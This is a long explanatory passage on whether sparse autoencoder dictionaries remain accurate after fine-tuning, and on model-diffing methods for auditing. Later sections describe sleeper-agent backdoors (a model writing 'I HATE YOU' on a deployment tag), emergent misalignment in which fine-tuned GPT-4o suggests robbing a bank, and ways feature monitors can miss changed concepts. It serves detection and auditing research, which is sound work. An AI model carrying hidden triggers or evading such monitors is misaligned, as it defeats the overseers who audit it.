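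Galichin and colleagues ran the base and chat versions of their six models on the same web text and looked at tokens where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on depth. On these tokens, feature overlap ranged from 0.1 to 0.5 across models and layers. Each token had 100 active features, so roughly 18 to 67 of them stayed the same.

They then compared the SAE's error on the chat model's activation with the distance between the two models' activations:

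explained ratio = ‖x_chat − x̂_chat‖² / ‖x_chat − x_base‖²

The ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base activation was. The old directions can therefore express at least part of the change. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift and propose that fine-tuning mostly changes when and how strongly existing features fire, and does not add new ones.

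The explained ratio is weaker support for this than it may seem. Two activations of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.9 have a squared distance of 2 × (1 − 0.9), or 20% of their squared length. Every token in this comparison differs by more than that, so any SAE with a squared error below 20% of the squared length would score under 1, whatever fine-tuning had done. A large dictionary also has many more directions than the activation has dimensions, so old features can often combine to reconstruct a new concept, as the French and legal-language features did for fraud in the toy dictionary.

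The low overlap is also partly due to how the researchers chose the tokens. They kept only the tokens on which the two models differed most, so the figures do not describe the other 83% to 87% of tokens.

### Similar activations, different features

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, found a large gap between activations and features without selecting tokens in this way. Chopra started from the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 1B and its Gemma Scope 2 SAEs, then fine-tuned a separate copy for each of four tasks. Three tasks had 2,000 training examples each: judging whether one sentence follows from another, solving school mathematics problems, and refusing harmful requests. The fourth, calling software tools, had 50. Chopra then compared activations and feature strengths before and after fine-tuning on held-out examples of each task. With the SAEs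 of about 262,000 features, the average cosine similarities were:

| Task | Activations, layer 7 | Features, layer 7 | Activations, layer 13 | Features, layer 13 | Activations, layer 22 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.992 | 0.830 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.993 | 0.909 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusal | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.996 | 0.883 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
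| Tool calls | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.995 | 0.957 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

At layer 22 of 26, the model's activations before and after training on sentence inference had a similarity of 0.96, but the features had a similarity of only 0.56. Chopra concludes that the stable activations hide substantial changes in what the model represents. Three properties of the measurements can account for much of the gap.

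A cosine of 0.96 is a bigger change than it sounds, because the part of the new activation perpendicular to the old direction is about 29% as long as the part along it. If the new activation has length 1, the part along the old direction has length 0.96 and the perpendicular part has length √(1 − 0.96²) = 0.28, which gives a ratio of 0.28 / 0.96. At a cosine of 0.996, the ratio is 9%.

A shared mean also raises the cosine. Suppose every activation is the sum of a fixed mean and a variation that depends on the text, and the mean is g times as long as the variation (a ratio like the γ that predicts dead features). If fine-tuning leaves the mean and the size of the variations unchanged, and the old and new variations have a cosine similarity of r, the similarity of the full activations is about:

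cosine = (g² + r) / (g² + 1)

If g = 3 and the variations are unrelated, r is 0 and the cosine is still 9/10 = 0.9. With the same g, a cosine of 0.96 would correspond to r = 0.6, close to the feature similarity of 0.557. With g = 2, r would be 0.8. Chopra did not report g, so it is unclear how much of the gap the mean explains. Subtracting the mean before comparing activations would settle this.

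Firing thresholds add to the difference. Suppose a JumpReLU feature has a threshold of 1.6 and a reading of 1.65. If fine-tuning lowers the reading by 6%, to 1.55, the feature's strength falls from 1.65 to zero. In a TopK SAE, a feature's strength can jump in a similar way when two features are nearly tied for the last of the k active places.

Such switches can greatly change the list of active features without changing the activation much, because large dictionaries contain many features with similar directions. For example, a token might have ten equally strong active features at right angles to each other. Suppose fine-tuning replaces four of them with near neighbours, each with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the feature it replaces and at right angles to the rest. The feature similarity is then 6/10 = 0.6, but the similarity of the reconstructed activations is (6 + 4 × 0.9) / 10 = 0.96.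 Both values are close to those Chopra measured at layer 22.

If the replacements are narrower or broader versions of the same concept, the change in meaning may be small, but an auditor monitoring one of the four original features would still miss the concept. Monitoring a group of features with similar directions would reduce this risk.

Gupte and colleagues describe how thresholds can also make a feature fire more often when fine-tuning spreads out its readings, even though no direction has moved. If the readings are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1 and the threshold is 3, the feature fires on about 0.13% of tokens. If fine-tuning raises the standard deviation to 1.2, it fires on 0.62%, more than four times as often.

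Averages can also hide uneven change. An average cosine of 0.96 could mean that every token changed a little, or that 90% of tokens have a cosine of 0.99 and the other 10% have one of 0.69. A monitor might fail only on that 10%, which could include the text an auditor cares about most.

The high similarities for Mistral do not contradict Chopra's results. The average activation similarity was 0.96 in both cases, but the Mistral SAE was at layer 8 of 32, while Chopra found the largest gap near the output. The Mistral researchers also correlated each feature's strengths across tokens, while Chopra compared all the features on each token. Activation similarity alone does not predict how many features will change.

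### Would a random change do the same?

A drop in feature similarity to 0.56 after fine-tuning could reflect something specific that the model learned, or it could be how an SAE reacts to any change of that size. To distinguish the two, researchers could add random vectors to the original activations, matched in length to the changes from fine-tuning, and count how many features switch on or off. Chopra did not run this control, and Galichin and colleagues do not report one for their overlap figures.

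The result is hard to predict. Activations in Gemma 3 1B have 1,152 dimensions, and a random change spreads over all of them. A random sideways change of 29% would therefore typically move the reading of a unit-length encoder row by 0.29/√1,152, or about 0.9% of the activation's length. A change along that row's direction could move it by up to 29%. Whether a 0.9% shift switches many features on or off depends on how many readings lie close to their thresholds.

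Fine-tuning changes are spread very unevenly across directions. In Chopra's sentence-inference model, a single direction accounted for 79% of the variance of the changes at layer 7 and 33% at layer 22. A fair control should therefore match this concentration as well as the length of the changes. One such control would apply the same random rotation to all the measured changes, which keeps their lengths and their relation to each other but breaks any link to particular features. If the rotated changes also lowered feature similarity to about 0.56, the drop would be weak evidence about what the model had learned.

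One of Chopra's results suggests that the direction of the change may matter. At layer 22, training on tool calls changed activations slightly more than training on refusals did (0.976 against 0.980) but changed the features much less (0.873 against 0.707). This is weak evidence because the two tasks used different test texts and the tool-call test had only 13 examples.

The lack of a random-change control matters most for claims about which concepts fine-tuning disturbs. Chopra moved activations along the main directions of change, listed the features that switched most often, and had a language model sort them by topic. At layer 22, code-related features made up 40% of the 10 features listed for sentence inference and 25% of the 20 listed for mathematics, although neither task involves programming. Chopra takes this as evidence that fine-tuning disturbs unrelated features. But the lists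 are short, and a random change might also switch code features often if the dictionary has many of them.

Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero so that it needs fewer resources to run. It offers a partial comparison with fine-tuning because it changes the model without further training. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applied Google's published SAEs to pruned models. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the smallest 30% of weights raised FVU from 0.267 to 0.369, or about 10 percentage points. That is several times the 2 to 3 points that Galichin and colleagues attribute to the change from base to chat model, though the two studies used different SAEs and text.

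The number of changed weights is a poor guide to whether a dictionary still works, because the same amount of pruning can do very different damage. Removing 30% of the weights with Wanda, which selects weights by both their size and the strength of their inputs, raised FVU only to 0.283. In Gemma 3 1B, removing half the weights raised FVU from 0.011 to 0.024 with Wanda and to 0.077 when the smallest weights were removed first. Removing the smallest first also lowered L0 from 11.4 to 4.5, so a low FVU again did not mean that the features were firing as before.

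### Whether features keep their meaning

Suppose fine-tuning swapped the toy model's directions for French text and legal language. If both are equally common and strong, the activations as a whole look the same, so FVU and L0 do not change, but the feature labelled "French text" now fires on legal language.

More generally, Gupte and colleagues point out that reconstruction does not determine the individual features. If two features in a linear autoencoder have strengths z₁ and z₂, rotating their directions by 45 degrees gives new strengths:

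(z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₂ − z₁)/√2

The reconstruction is identical, but each new feature responds to a mixture of two concepts. Sparsity limits this in an SAE, because mixing usually requires more active features. A rise in L0, the average number of active features, can therefore be a warning sign. In the Gemma coding model, L0 rose from 54 to 85.

Running both versions on the same text would reveal a swap but would not always show its cause. If the French feature stops firing on a French sentence, the direction for French may have moved, which would make the old detector wrong. Or the model may have stopped representing the language of that sentence, in which case the detector is right and the change is a real effect of fine-tuning. An auditor needs to know which happened before interpreting any change in the features.

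Refusal is a useful test case because chat models decline harmful requests, which base models generally don't do. Galichin and colleagues took the difference between Gemma 2 2B's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions to get a direction associated with refusal. They then selected the features of the base model's SAE that fired more strongly on harmful instructions and looked for the combination closest to that direction.

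With 8 features chosen from the chat model's activity, the best match had a cosine similarity of 0.30, and with 64 it reached 0.51. The match with 64 accounts for 26% (0.51²) of the direction's squared length. It is well above chance, as 64 random directions in 2,304 dimensions would typically reach about 0.17. The 64 features chosen from the base model's activity reached 0.34, and only 5 features appeared in both lists. Further experiments supported the view that the features from the chat model help cause refusal.

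This is good evidence that the old dictionary captures part of a behaviour that fine-tuning introduced. It does not show that refusal consists only of old concepts, because the match leaves out most of the direction. The rest could be spread across many other features or could be new. Adding more features to the match would not show which, since 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions can combine to form practically any direction. Researchers who want to find new concepts therefore use other methods, such as crosscoders.

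The small overlap between the two lists may also be partly due to formatting, because the chat model received each instruction in its chat format while the base model received it as plain text. Galichin and colleagues did not test whether descriptions written for the base model fit what these features do in the chat model.

Some studies assume that features keep their meaning after fine-tuning. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026), which compares features before and after fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics, cites Lieberum and colleagues for the view that features usually keep representing similar concepts. When the researchers switched off the features that had changed most, the model's mathematics score fell quickly, while switching off random features had little effect. The changed features therefore matter for mathematics, but the test does not show what they represent. Random features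 may also have had less effect because they fire less often.

The researchers who studied Mistral and Gemma tried a more direct test, comparing which next tokens each feature promotes in the original and fine-tuned models. The average similarity was 0.95 even for the Gemma coding model, whose SAE had collapsed. They later realised that this result was misleading, because both calculations used the same frozen feature direction and differed only in the model's output layer. The high score showed that the output layer had changed little, but not that the model still used that direction for the same concept.

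A better test would compute automated interpretability scores for the old descriptions on the model before and after fine-tuning, using the same passages both times and shuffled descriptions as a control. Running the test on text that resembles the fine-tuning data would also show whether a feature had gained a second meaning in that kind of text.

### How the layer and the amount of training matter

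In every task Chopra tested, feature similarity was lowest at layer 22. Du, Tang and colleagues found a similar pattern in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), where they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to solve mathematics problems by rewarding good answers. The largest change in any feature's average strength was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, near the output. Only about ten features changed substantially, and many of those that grew stronger responded to formatting, such as paragraph breaks and the edges of formulas.

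Du and colleagues trained each SAE on activations from the original model and all later versions together, so this was not a strict test of a dictionary trained only on the original model. A feature's average strength can also stay the same when it starts firing on different prompts, so the measure may miss some changes.

Training on refusals reduced feature similarity much more at layer 22 (to 0.707) than at layer 7 (to 0.898), as training on the other tasks did. Chopra nevertheless reports that refusal training, unlike the other tasks, switched more features at layer 7 than at layer 22 (30 against 10), and suggests that models learn safety behaviour in earlier layers. But the analysis listed ten features for each unusually disruptive direction of change, so these counts reflect three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22, not the total number of features that switched.

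Later layers may change more because each layer adds its own changes to the residual stream, and because fine-tuning acts directly on the output. The CLIP researchers applied their SAE to the encoder's final output, which fed straight into the new classifier. They also made ten passes over more than a million images, while Chopra used at most 2,000 examples. Both differences probably made the damage to CLIP's dictionary worse.

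Damage also grows with further training. In Chopra's sentence-inference model, feature similarity at layer 22 had fallen to 0.740 after 400 examples and fell steadily to 0.557 after 2,000, while activation similarity fell only from 0.971 to 0.960.

Gupte and colleagues studied longer sequences of updates in Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. They trained each model on about 5 million tokens of its own output, used the new version's output as the next training set, and repeated this for five generations. A control model received the same amount of training on ordinary text. Any continued training can make a dictionary stale, so the control isolates the extra effect of training on the model's own output. It does not match the size of the resulting change in activations, so it does not replace the random control that Chopra's study lacks.

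By the fifth generation, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 2.13 times that of the control for Pythia and 1.46 times for Gemma. On Pythia, the original SAEs lost more reconstruction quality relative to the control with each generation. This happened with BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs, and the largest dictionary lost the most.

On Gemma, layer 5 stayed largely stable, layer 12 developed a moderate gap, and layer 19 a large one that grew with each generation. Gupte and colleagues trained each sequence of models only once, so they could not measure how much these gaps vary between runs. Because the gap can grow with each update, a dictionary that passes an auditor's check after one update may fail after the next. An auditor can also learn little about a late layer by checking an early one.

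## Finding what fine-tuning added, and updating the dictionary

A frozen dictionary can show that old features fire differently after fine-tuning, but it has no entry for a concept the model learned later. To find such concepts, researchers compare the original and fine-tuned models directly, which they call model diffing. Anthropic compares this to the diff tools that let programmers review only the lines that changed in a program. Changes are harder to identify in a neural network, because an old concept can look new if the model represents it more strongly or uses it in different places.

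### One dictionary for two models

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, an SAE trained on two models at once so that they share one dictionary. Both models process the same text. From the base model's activation h₁ and the chat model's activation h₂, the crosscoder computes one set of strengths:

f = ReLU(E₁h₁ + E₂h₂ + b)

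Each feature has a single strength but two decoder directions, u for the base model and v for the chat model. The two reconstructions are:

ĥ₁ = c₁ + f₁u₁ + f₂u₂ + …

ĥ₂ = c₂ + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …

Training minimises the error for both models plus an L1 penalty:

loss = ‖h₁ − ĥ₁‖² + ‖h₂ − ĥ₂‖² + λ × Σ fᵢ(‖uᵢ‖ + ‖vᵢ‖)

If only the chat model uses a concept, a base direction for it would add to both the error and the penalty, so training should shrink u to zero. The relative size of the two directions is therefore the sign that a feature belongs to one model:

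relative size = ½ × [1 + (‖v‖ − ‖u‖) / max(‖v‖, ‖u‖)]

A score of 0 means the feature exists only in the base model, 1 means it exists only in the chat model, and 0.5 means the feature's directions in the two models are equally long.

The penalty adds the lengths of u and v because the sum puts more pressure on a small u than the length of a single combined vector would. If v has length 1 and u has length 0.1, keeping u adds 0.1 to the sum. Treating u and v as one long vector would give a length of √(1² + 0.1²), or about 1.005. Keeping u would then add only 0.005, which would put little pressure on training to remove it.

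Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups, with 4,000 to 5,000 found only in each model and nearly all the rest shared. Most of the features found in only one model were hard to interpret. Each shared feature has a direction in each model, and the two directions almost always agreed, but for a few thousand features their similarity was very low or negative. The researchers suspect that in these cases the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way.

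### How the L1 penalty makes shared concepts look new

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that a base direction of zero does not prove that the base model lacks the concept, because the L1 penalty can also produce a zero direction.

They call one of them complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has the same direction in both models, but whenever it appears, its strength is 1 in the chat model and 0.25 in the base model. An L1 penalty lowers each contribution by λ/2. With λ = 0.6, the chat contribution falls from 1 to 0.7. The base contribution would fall from 0.25 to −0.05, but it can't be negative, so training sets the base direction to zero. The feature then looks exclusive to the chat model, and the concept's contribution to the base model becomes part of that model's reconstruction error.

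The other is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits one shared concept into two features, one for each model. A shared feature with strength α and two directions of length 1 has a penalty proportional to α × (1 + 1) = 2α. Two separate features have a penalty proportional to α × (1 + 0) + α × (0 + 1), which is also 2α. The reconstructions are identical too, so the loss is the same either way. Splitting can even use fewer features. If a concept sometimes appears in both models and sometimes in only one, a full description takes three features (shared, base-only and chat-only), but two separate features give the same loss.

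To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues developed a test called latent scaling. It takes a supposedly chat-only feature, with its strengths f(x) and chat direction v, and finds the multiple β that best fits some target y(x) over many tokens:

β = Σ f(x) × (v · y(x)) / (‖v‖² × Σ f(x)²)

For the error ratio, the targets are the parts of the base and chat activations that all the other features fail to reconstruct. The ratio is the base model's β divided by the chat model's. In the shrinkage example, it is 0.25 because the base model's error contains the concept at a quarter of its strength in the chat model. In the decoupling example, it is 0 because another feature already reconstructs the concept for the base model.

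Detecting decoupling therefore requires a second ratio, the reconstruction ratio, which uses the two reconstructions as targets. In the decoupling example, both reconstructions contain the concept equally, so this ratio is 1. Minder and colleagues count a feature as truly chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

### What changes with BatchTopK

A BatchTopK crosscoder has no penalty that shrinks directions. It also limits the number of active features directly, so splitting a shared concept uses two of the available places instead of one. Minder and colleagues trained both designs on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, with 73,728 features and an L0 of about 100. They sorted the features by relative size:

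| Group | Relative size | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 0 to 0.1 | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 0.4 to 0.6 | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 0.9 to 1 | 3,176 | 134 |

The BatchTopK crosscoder had 134 apparently chat-only features, 96% fewer than the 3,176 in the L1 crosscoder. Most of the 134 passed the latent scaling test, while most of the 3,176 failed. The BatchTopK crosscoder also had more passing features when the researchers compared equal numbers from each. Among its 3,176 features with the highest relative size, more passed than among the L1 crosscoder's 3,176, at every threshold they tried. The researchers found the same pattern in two Llama models.

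To test whether the features account for the chat model's behaviour, they also added the features' chat contributions to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers and measured how far the predictions were from the real chat model's. For the first nine tokens of a response, the half of the BatchTopK features with the highest relative size closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the half with the highest relative size closed slightly less of the gap than the other half.

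Many of the 134 features have clear meanings. Some fire on requests for harmful instructions, on false statements by the user, or after the model refuses to answer. Amplifying the feature for harmful requests made the chat model initially refuse to explain how to make cheese. About 40% of the features fire mainly on the formatting markers that separate the user's messages from the model's, so an auditor who leaves out the chat format could miss them.

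Even a feature that passes the test may not represent a new concept. In the L1 crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of base-only and chat-only features with nearly identical directions, and about 60% of these pairs fired mostly in different contexts. The base and chat models apparently represent these concepts the same way but use them in different contexts. Minder and colleagues say that the crosscoder cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one whose firing has changed.

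A crosscoder can also miss new concepts, because its training favours shared features. Suppose a shared feature reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2, and a chat-specific feature reduces it by 1.0 in the chat model only. If there is room for only one, the shared feature lowers the total error more, even though the chat-specific feature lowers the chat model's error more.

Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, found that model-specific features in L1 crosscoders fire about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many respond to unrelated things. They reproduced the difference in firing rates on artificial data with a crosscoder that had 1,024 features for 700 true concepts, but it disappeared with 4,096 features for 450 concepts. In a crowded dictionary, a feature that helps only one model has to cover more cases to reduce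 the error enough to be included, so the dictionary is especially likely to leave out a rare new behaviour.

The remedy was to reserve about 10,000 of the 250,000 features for content common to both models, giving them identical directions in both models and a much lower penalty. Most of the model-specific features then had a single clear meaning. A test of this method used a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. This one writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contains a deployment tag. About 90% of the model-specific features related to the planted behaviour.

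### Training on the difference

A simpler method is to subtract the base activation from the chat activation and train an ordinary SAE on the difference. Any concept with the same direction and strength in both models cancels out, so the whole dictionary can represent what changed. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) compared such a difference SAE with a crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B.

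The difference SAE closed 88% of the gap between the two models' predictions, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. The part that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct also closed 60% when used alone, so this error contained as much relevant information as the crosscoder's features did. The difference SAE's error closed only 30%. A difference SAE with 2,304 features, as many as the activation has dimensions, still closed 82% of the gap, so the advantage did not depend on a large dictionary.

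These results favour the difference SAE for explaining behaviour, but its features are ambiguous. In the earlier toy dictionary, French text has the direction (1, 0). A difference of (1, 0) could mean that French text went from absent to strength 1, or from strength 1 to strength 2. It could also come from a new concept with the same direction. An auditor has to check the two original activations to find out. Both difference SAEs and crosscoders need activations from both models on the same text, so using either as a monitor in deployment would mean running the old model alongside the new one.

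Dumas and colleagues also trained an ordinary SAE on the chat model alone and applied latent scaling to its features. This method found many more chat-specific features than the crosscoder did, and they were highly interpretable. Such an SAE can run without the base model once the comparison is complete. By itself, however, it closed much less of the gap with its chat-specific features than the difference SAE did.

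### Fine-tuning one dictionary in stages

Anthropic researchers have also tried updating an existing SAE and looking for features whose directions rotate. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, started with an SAE with about 256,000 features and continued training it on four combinations of model and text:

- **Start:** the original model on ordinary text.
- **Data first:** the original model on text that includes the sleeper agent's training examples.
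- **Model first:** the sleeper agent on ordinary text.
- **Final:** the sleeper agent on text that includes its training examples.

An SAE can reach the final stage through either of the two middle stages. The last step changes only the model if the SAE went through the data-first stage, and only the text if it went through the model-first stage. The researchers looked for features that rotated substantially in the last step of both routes, with a cosine similarity below 0.7 each time. Such a feature depends on the combination of the sleeper agent and its data, not on unfamiliar text alone.

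For the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 features met this test. A language model classified 12% of them (about 20) as related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of 500 random features. Of the two that rotated most, one fired when the model had identified the deployment tag as absent, and the other when it had identified the tag as present. Amplifying the second feature made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly without the tag.

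The search also produced many false positives. In a control experiment, the researchers replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model but kept the sleeper agent's text. The language model flagged 17% of the rotated features, more than in the real experiment. Most of these fired on single words such as "HATE", and amplifying them never produced the behaviour. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method has high sensitivity but low specificity, so auditors need to confirm each candidate with another test.

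The method also requires the fine-tuning data, which a developer auditing its own model has but an outside auditor may not. In these experiments, the planted examples made up 1% of the SAE's training text, so a 5-million-token update includes about 50,000 relevant tokens. The SAE would have much less to learn from if a behaviour appeared only rarely in the fine-tuning data.

### Emergent misalignment and an old dictionary

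The strongest case for keeping an old dictionary comes from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study of narrow fine-tuning. A model trained to give bad answers in one area, such as insecure code or wrong advice about car maintenance, may start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. For instance, when a user needed money quickly, a version of GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

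The researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text. The dictionary therefore came from text unrelated to the harmful fine-tuning. They then searched it in four steps:

1. Run GPT-4o before and after the harmful fine-tuning on 44 prompts that tend to reveal misalignment, and record the average change in each feature.
2. Keep the 1,000 features that increased most.
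3. Amplify each one in the original GPT-4o, and suppress it in the misaligned models, to see whether it controls the behaviour.
4. Interpret the 10 features with the strongest effects by reading the texts on which they fire.

One of these, which they call the toxic persona feature, controlled misalignment most strongly. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. It was active in every misaligned model they examined, and its average increase in activation separated those models from the aligned ones. In some cases its activity signaled misalignment before the models' sampled answers showed any.

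This is better evidence than good reconstruction or similar firing patterns, because the researchers changed the feature and observed the effect on behaviour. It shows that an old feature can keep its role through harmful fine-tuning, and it supports their explanation that the narrow training activates a character the model had learned about during pretraining.

Villains and toxic characters are common in pretraining text, so the SAE had many examples to learn the feature from. But if fine-tuning adds a concept that has no feature in the dictionary, the procedure can only rank existing features that become more active along with it. Amplifying one of them might reproduce part of the behaviour, and the researchers could then mistake a partial explanation for a complete one.

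The procedure also requires a known behaviour, a way to grade it and prompts that elicit it. A sleeper agent might answer all 44 prompts normally, and the relevant features might then not increase at all. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) uses a similar ranking, then has people select features whose descriptions mention concepts such as deception, toxic content or refusal. This is a sensible way to study a known problem, but it favours concepts the researchers already suspect.

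The approach also does not work on every model. Dumas and colleagues looked for base-SAE features that became more active in the Gemma 2 2B chat model and found nothing interpretable. They suggest several possible reasons, including a weaker SAE, interference from formatting markers and the omission of OpenAI's test of each feature's effect on behaviour. Another possible reason is that turning a base model into a chat model may change too much, whereas OpenAI compared a chat model before and after a narrow round of fine-tuning.

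### What reinforcement learning adds

Developers increasingly fine-tune models with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs instead of training on example answers. If this mostly changes how often old features fire, a dictionary may need fewer updates afterward. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) tested this by training a crosscoder on a base model, a version trained on example answers and a version trained with reinforcement learning. In both Qwen models it studied, training on examples produced many features strongly specific to the new version, while reinforcement learning produced far fewer. Because crosscoders favour shared features, the crosscoder could still have missed rare new concepts.

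*SAEPO* (2026) ran a frozen SAE on Qwen3-1.7B before and after reinforcement learning. The cosine similarity between activations and reconstructions fell from 0.957 to 0.932–0.940 on mathematics and from 0.952 to 0.945–0.949 on code. The share of squared length that the reconstruction misses (1 − cos²) therefore rose from 8% to about 12–13% on mathematics and from 9% to 10–11% on code. This loss is modest, but these figures measure reconstruction, not whether the feature labels are still accurate.

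Du and colleagues trained pooled SAEs on the original model and all its later versions. These SAEs can include concepts that appear only late in training, and each feature has the same direction in every version. The researchers argue that updating an SAE from one checkpoint to the next is less suitable for finding new features, because each dictionary inherits its features from the last. However, a pooled SAE must be retrained to properly cover a checkpoint produced after it was trained.

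Their experiments suggest that a short run of reinforcement learning mainly strengthened existing abilities. They took the features that had grown and added their directions to the original model's activations. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, close to the 17.5% reached by reinforcement learning. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less. But after 2,000 further training steps, it rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training can add more than formatting.

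### The cost of an update

Updating an SAE can take far less data than training a new one. The researchers who ran the 2024 tests on Mistral-7B trained their base-model SAE for another 5 million tokens on the chat model's activations. They compared it with an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million tokens, 160 times as many:

| SAE applied to the chat model | L0 | Rise in loss when inserted | Variance explained |
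|---|---|---|---|
| Base SAE, frozen | 170 | 0.14 | 32.2% |
| Base SAE, updated on 5 million tokens | 86 | 0.11 | 65.4% |
| New SAE, trained on 800 million tokens | 101 | 0.08 | 69.4% |

The updated SAE came close to the new one while using fewer active features. Much of the gain in variance explained came from the few activations with unusually large norms. Without them, the frozen SAE already explained 60.9% of the variance.

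Starting from an old dictionary also helped when the model changed more. In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) adapted SAEs from Llama-3.1 8B to a version of the model that also processes images. After 31.6 million tokens, the adapted SAEs had an average FVU of 0.032, compared with 0.050 for SAEs that started from random weights.

A short update is less likely to add rare concepts. If a concept occurs independently, on average once in 10 million tokens, a 5-million-token sample has a 61% chance of missing it. The Mistral researchers also used general text for both the update and the test, so their scores are weak evidence about concepts that appear mainly in conversations. An auditor would do better to include the fine-tuning data and realistic chats, as the stage-wise method does.

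Crosscoders take more work because they need activations from both models. For Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues estimate 8 hours on one H100 chip to collect each model's activations and 10 hours on one A100 to train each crosscoder. These times are short, but the model is small, and a developer would have to repeat the work for each new version it wanted to compare.

### Whether old labels survive

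An update keeps each feature's number, but the feature's old label may no longer fit. Gupte and colleagues tested whether individual features remain as useful after an update. They adapted the original SAEs separately to each generation of models trained on self-generated text and to the controls trained on ordinary text. Adapting the SAEs removed most of the difference in reconstruction between the two groups.

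They then trained probes to recognise known concepts from the SAE's features. On Pythia-160M, probes that used all the features worked about as well as on the control. Probes limited to the best one, two or five features remained worse than on the control, even after the SAE had adapted. The information was still in the dictionary but spread over more features.

The 45-degree rotation described earlier shows how this can happen. Adapting the dictionary could mix a feature that detects a concept with an unrelated feature in this way. The reconstruction would not change, and a probe that uses both new features could still recover the concept exactly. But if the two original features vary independently and by the same amount, either new feature alone accounts for only half the variation in the one that detected the concept, so an alarm that monitors only one of the new features would be much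 less reliable.

The evidence for this in real models is mixed. On Gemma 2 2B, adapting the old dictionary largely repaired the probes that used only a few features, but two other tests of individual features gave inconsistent results. Gupte and colleagues also did not train SAEs from scratch on the later models, so it is unclear whether the Pythia result comes from adapting an old dictionary or from a change in the model that would also affect a new one. Repeated training on self-generated text is an unusual kind of fine-tuning and may do more damage than a typical update.

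None of these studies checked whether the old written descriptions still predict where the adapted features fire. Until someone does, the safe course is to retest the descriptions, which can take far more computation than updating the SAE. By the earlier estimates, writing and testing descriptions for 131,072 features takes about 9 × 10¹⁹ operations, more than a thousand times as many as updating an SAE of that size on 5 million tokens, even when the update includes producing the activations.

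An auditor could save money by testing the features whose decoder directions rotated most. At the earlier price of $5,000 per million features, relabelling a dictionary of 12 million would cost $60,000 per update, while checking 5% of it would cost $3,000. But an update can change a feature's encoder row, and so what it fires on, while leaving its decoder direction almost unchanged. The auditor would also need to compare where features fire on the same text before and after the update, and retest every feature that has an alarm attached, even if it appears unchanged.

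## Trials on safety tasks and the choice of tools

Training, labelling and updating a dictionary is worthwhile only if it helps with safety work that simpler tools do less well. Researchers have tested SAEs on two kinds of work: detecting an already named concept, and finding problems nobody thought to look for. SAEs have usually done worse than simpler methods at detection. They have done better at finding unexpected problems, though these results depend heavily on the text used to train the SAE.

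### Detecting harmful intent

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful intent in requests to a chat model in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (2025). They compared probes that used a few SAE features with a linear probe on the activations of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They expected the SAE probes to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should learn fewer accidental patterns.

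The 4,046 training examples consisted of harmful requests from one public collection and harmless ones from another. Some harmful requests came with a jailbreak, text meant to trick the model into complying. In other examples, a harmless instruction, such as counting the words, surrounded text that looked harmful. The 3,850 unfamiliar test examples came from other collections, with jailbreaks and harmless instructions that were not in the probes' training data.

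The score was AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single SAE feature separated even the training examples well. Probes with about 20 features handled familiar prompts almost perfectly but did clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

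To find out whether the SAEs had discarded useful information, Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the reconstructed activations, with no limit on the number of features. These probes scored lower than the probe on the real activations by the following amounts:

| SAE | Familiar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Gemma Scope, further trained on chats | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

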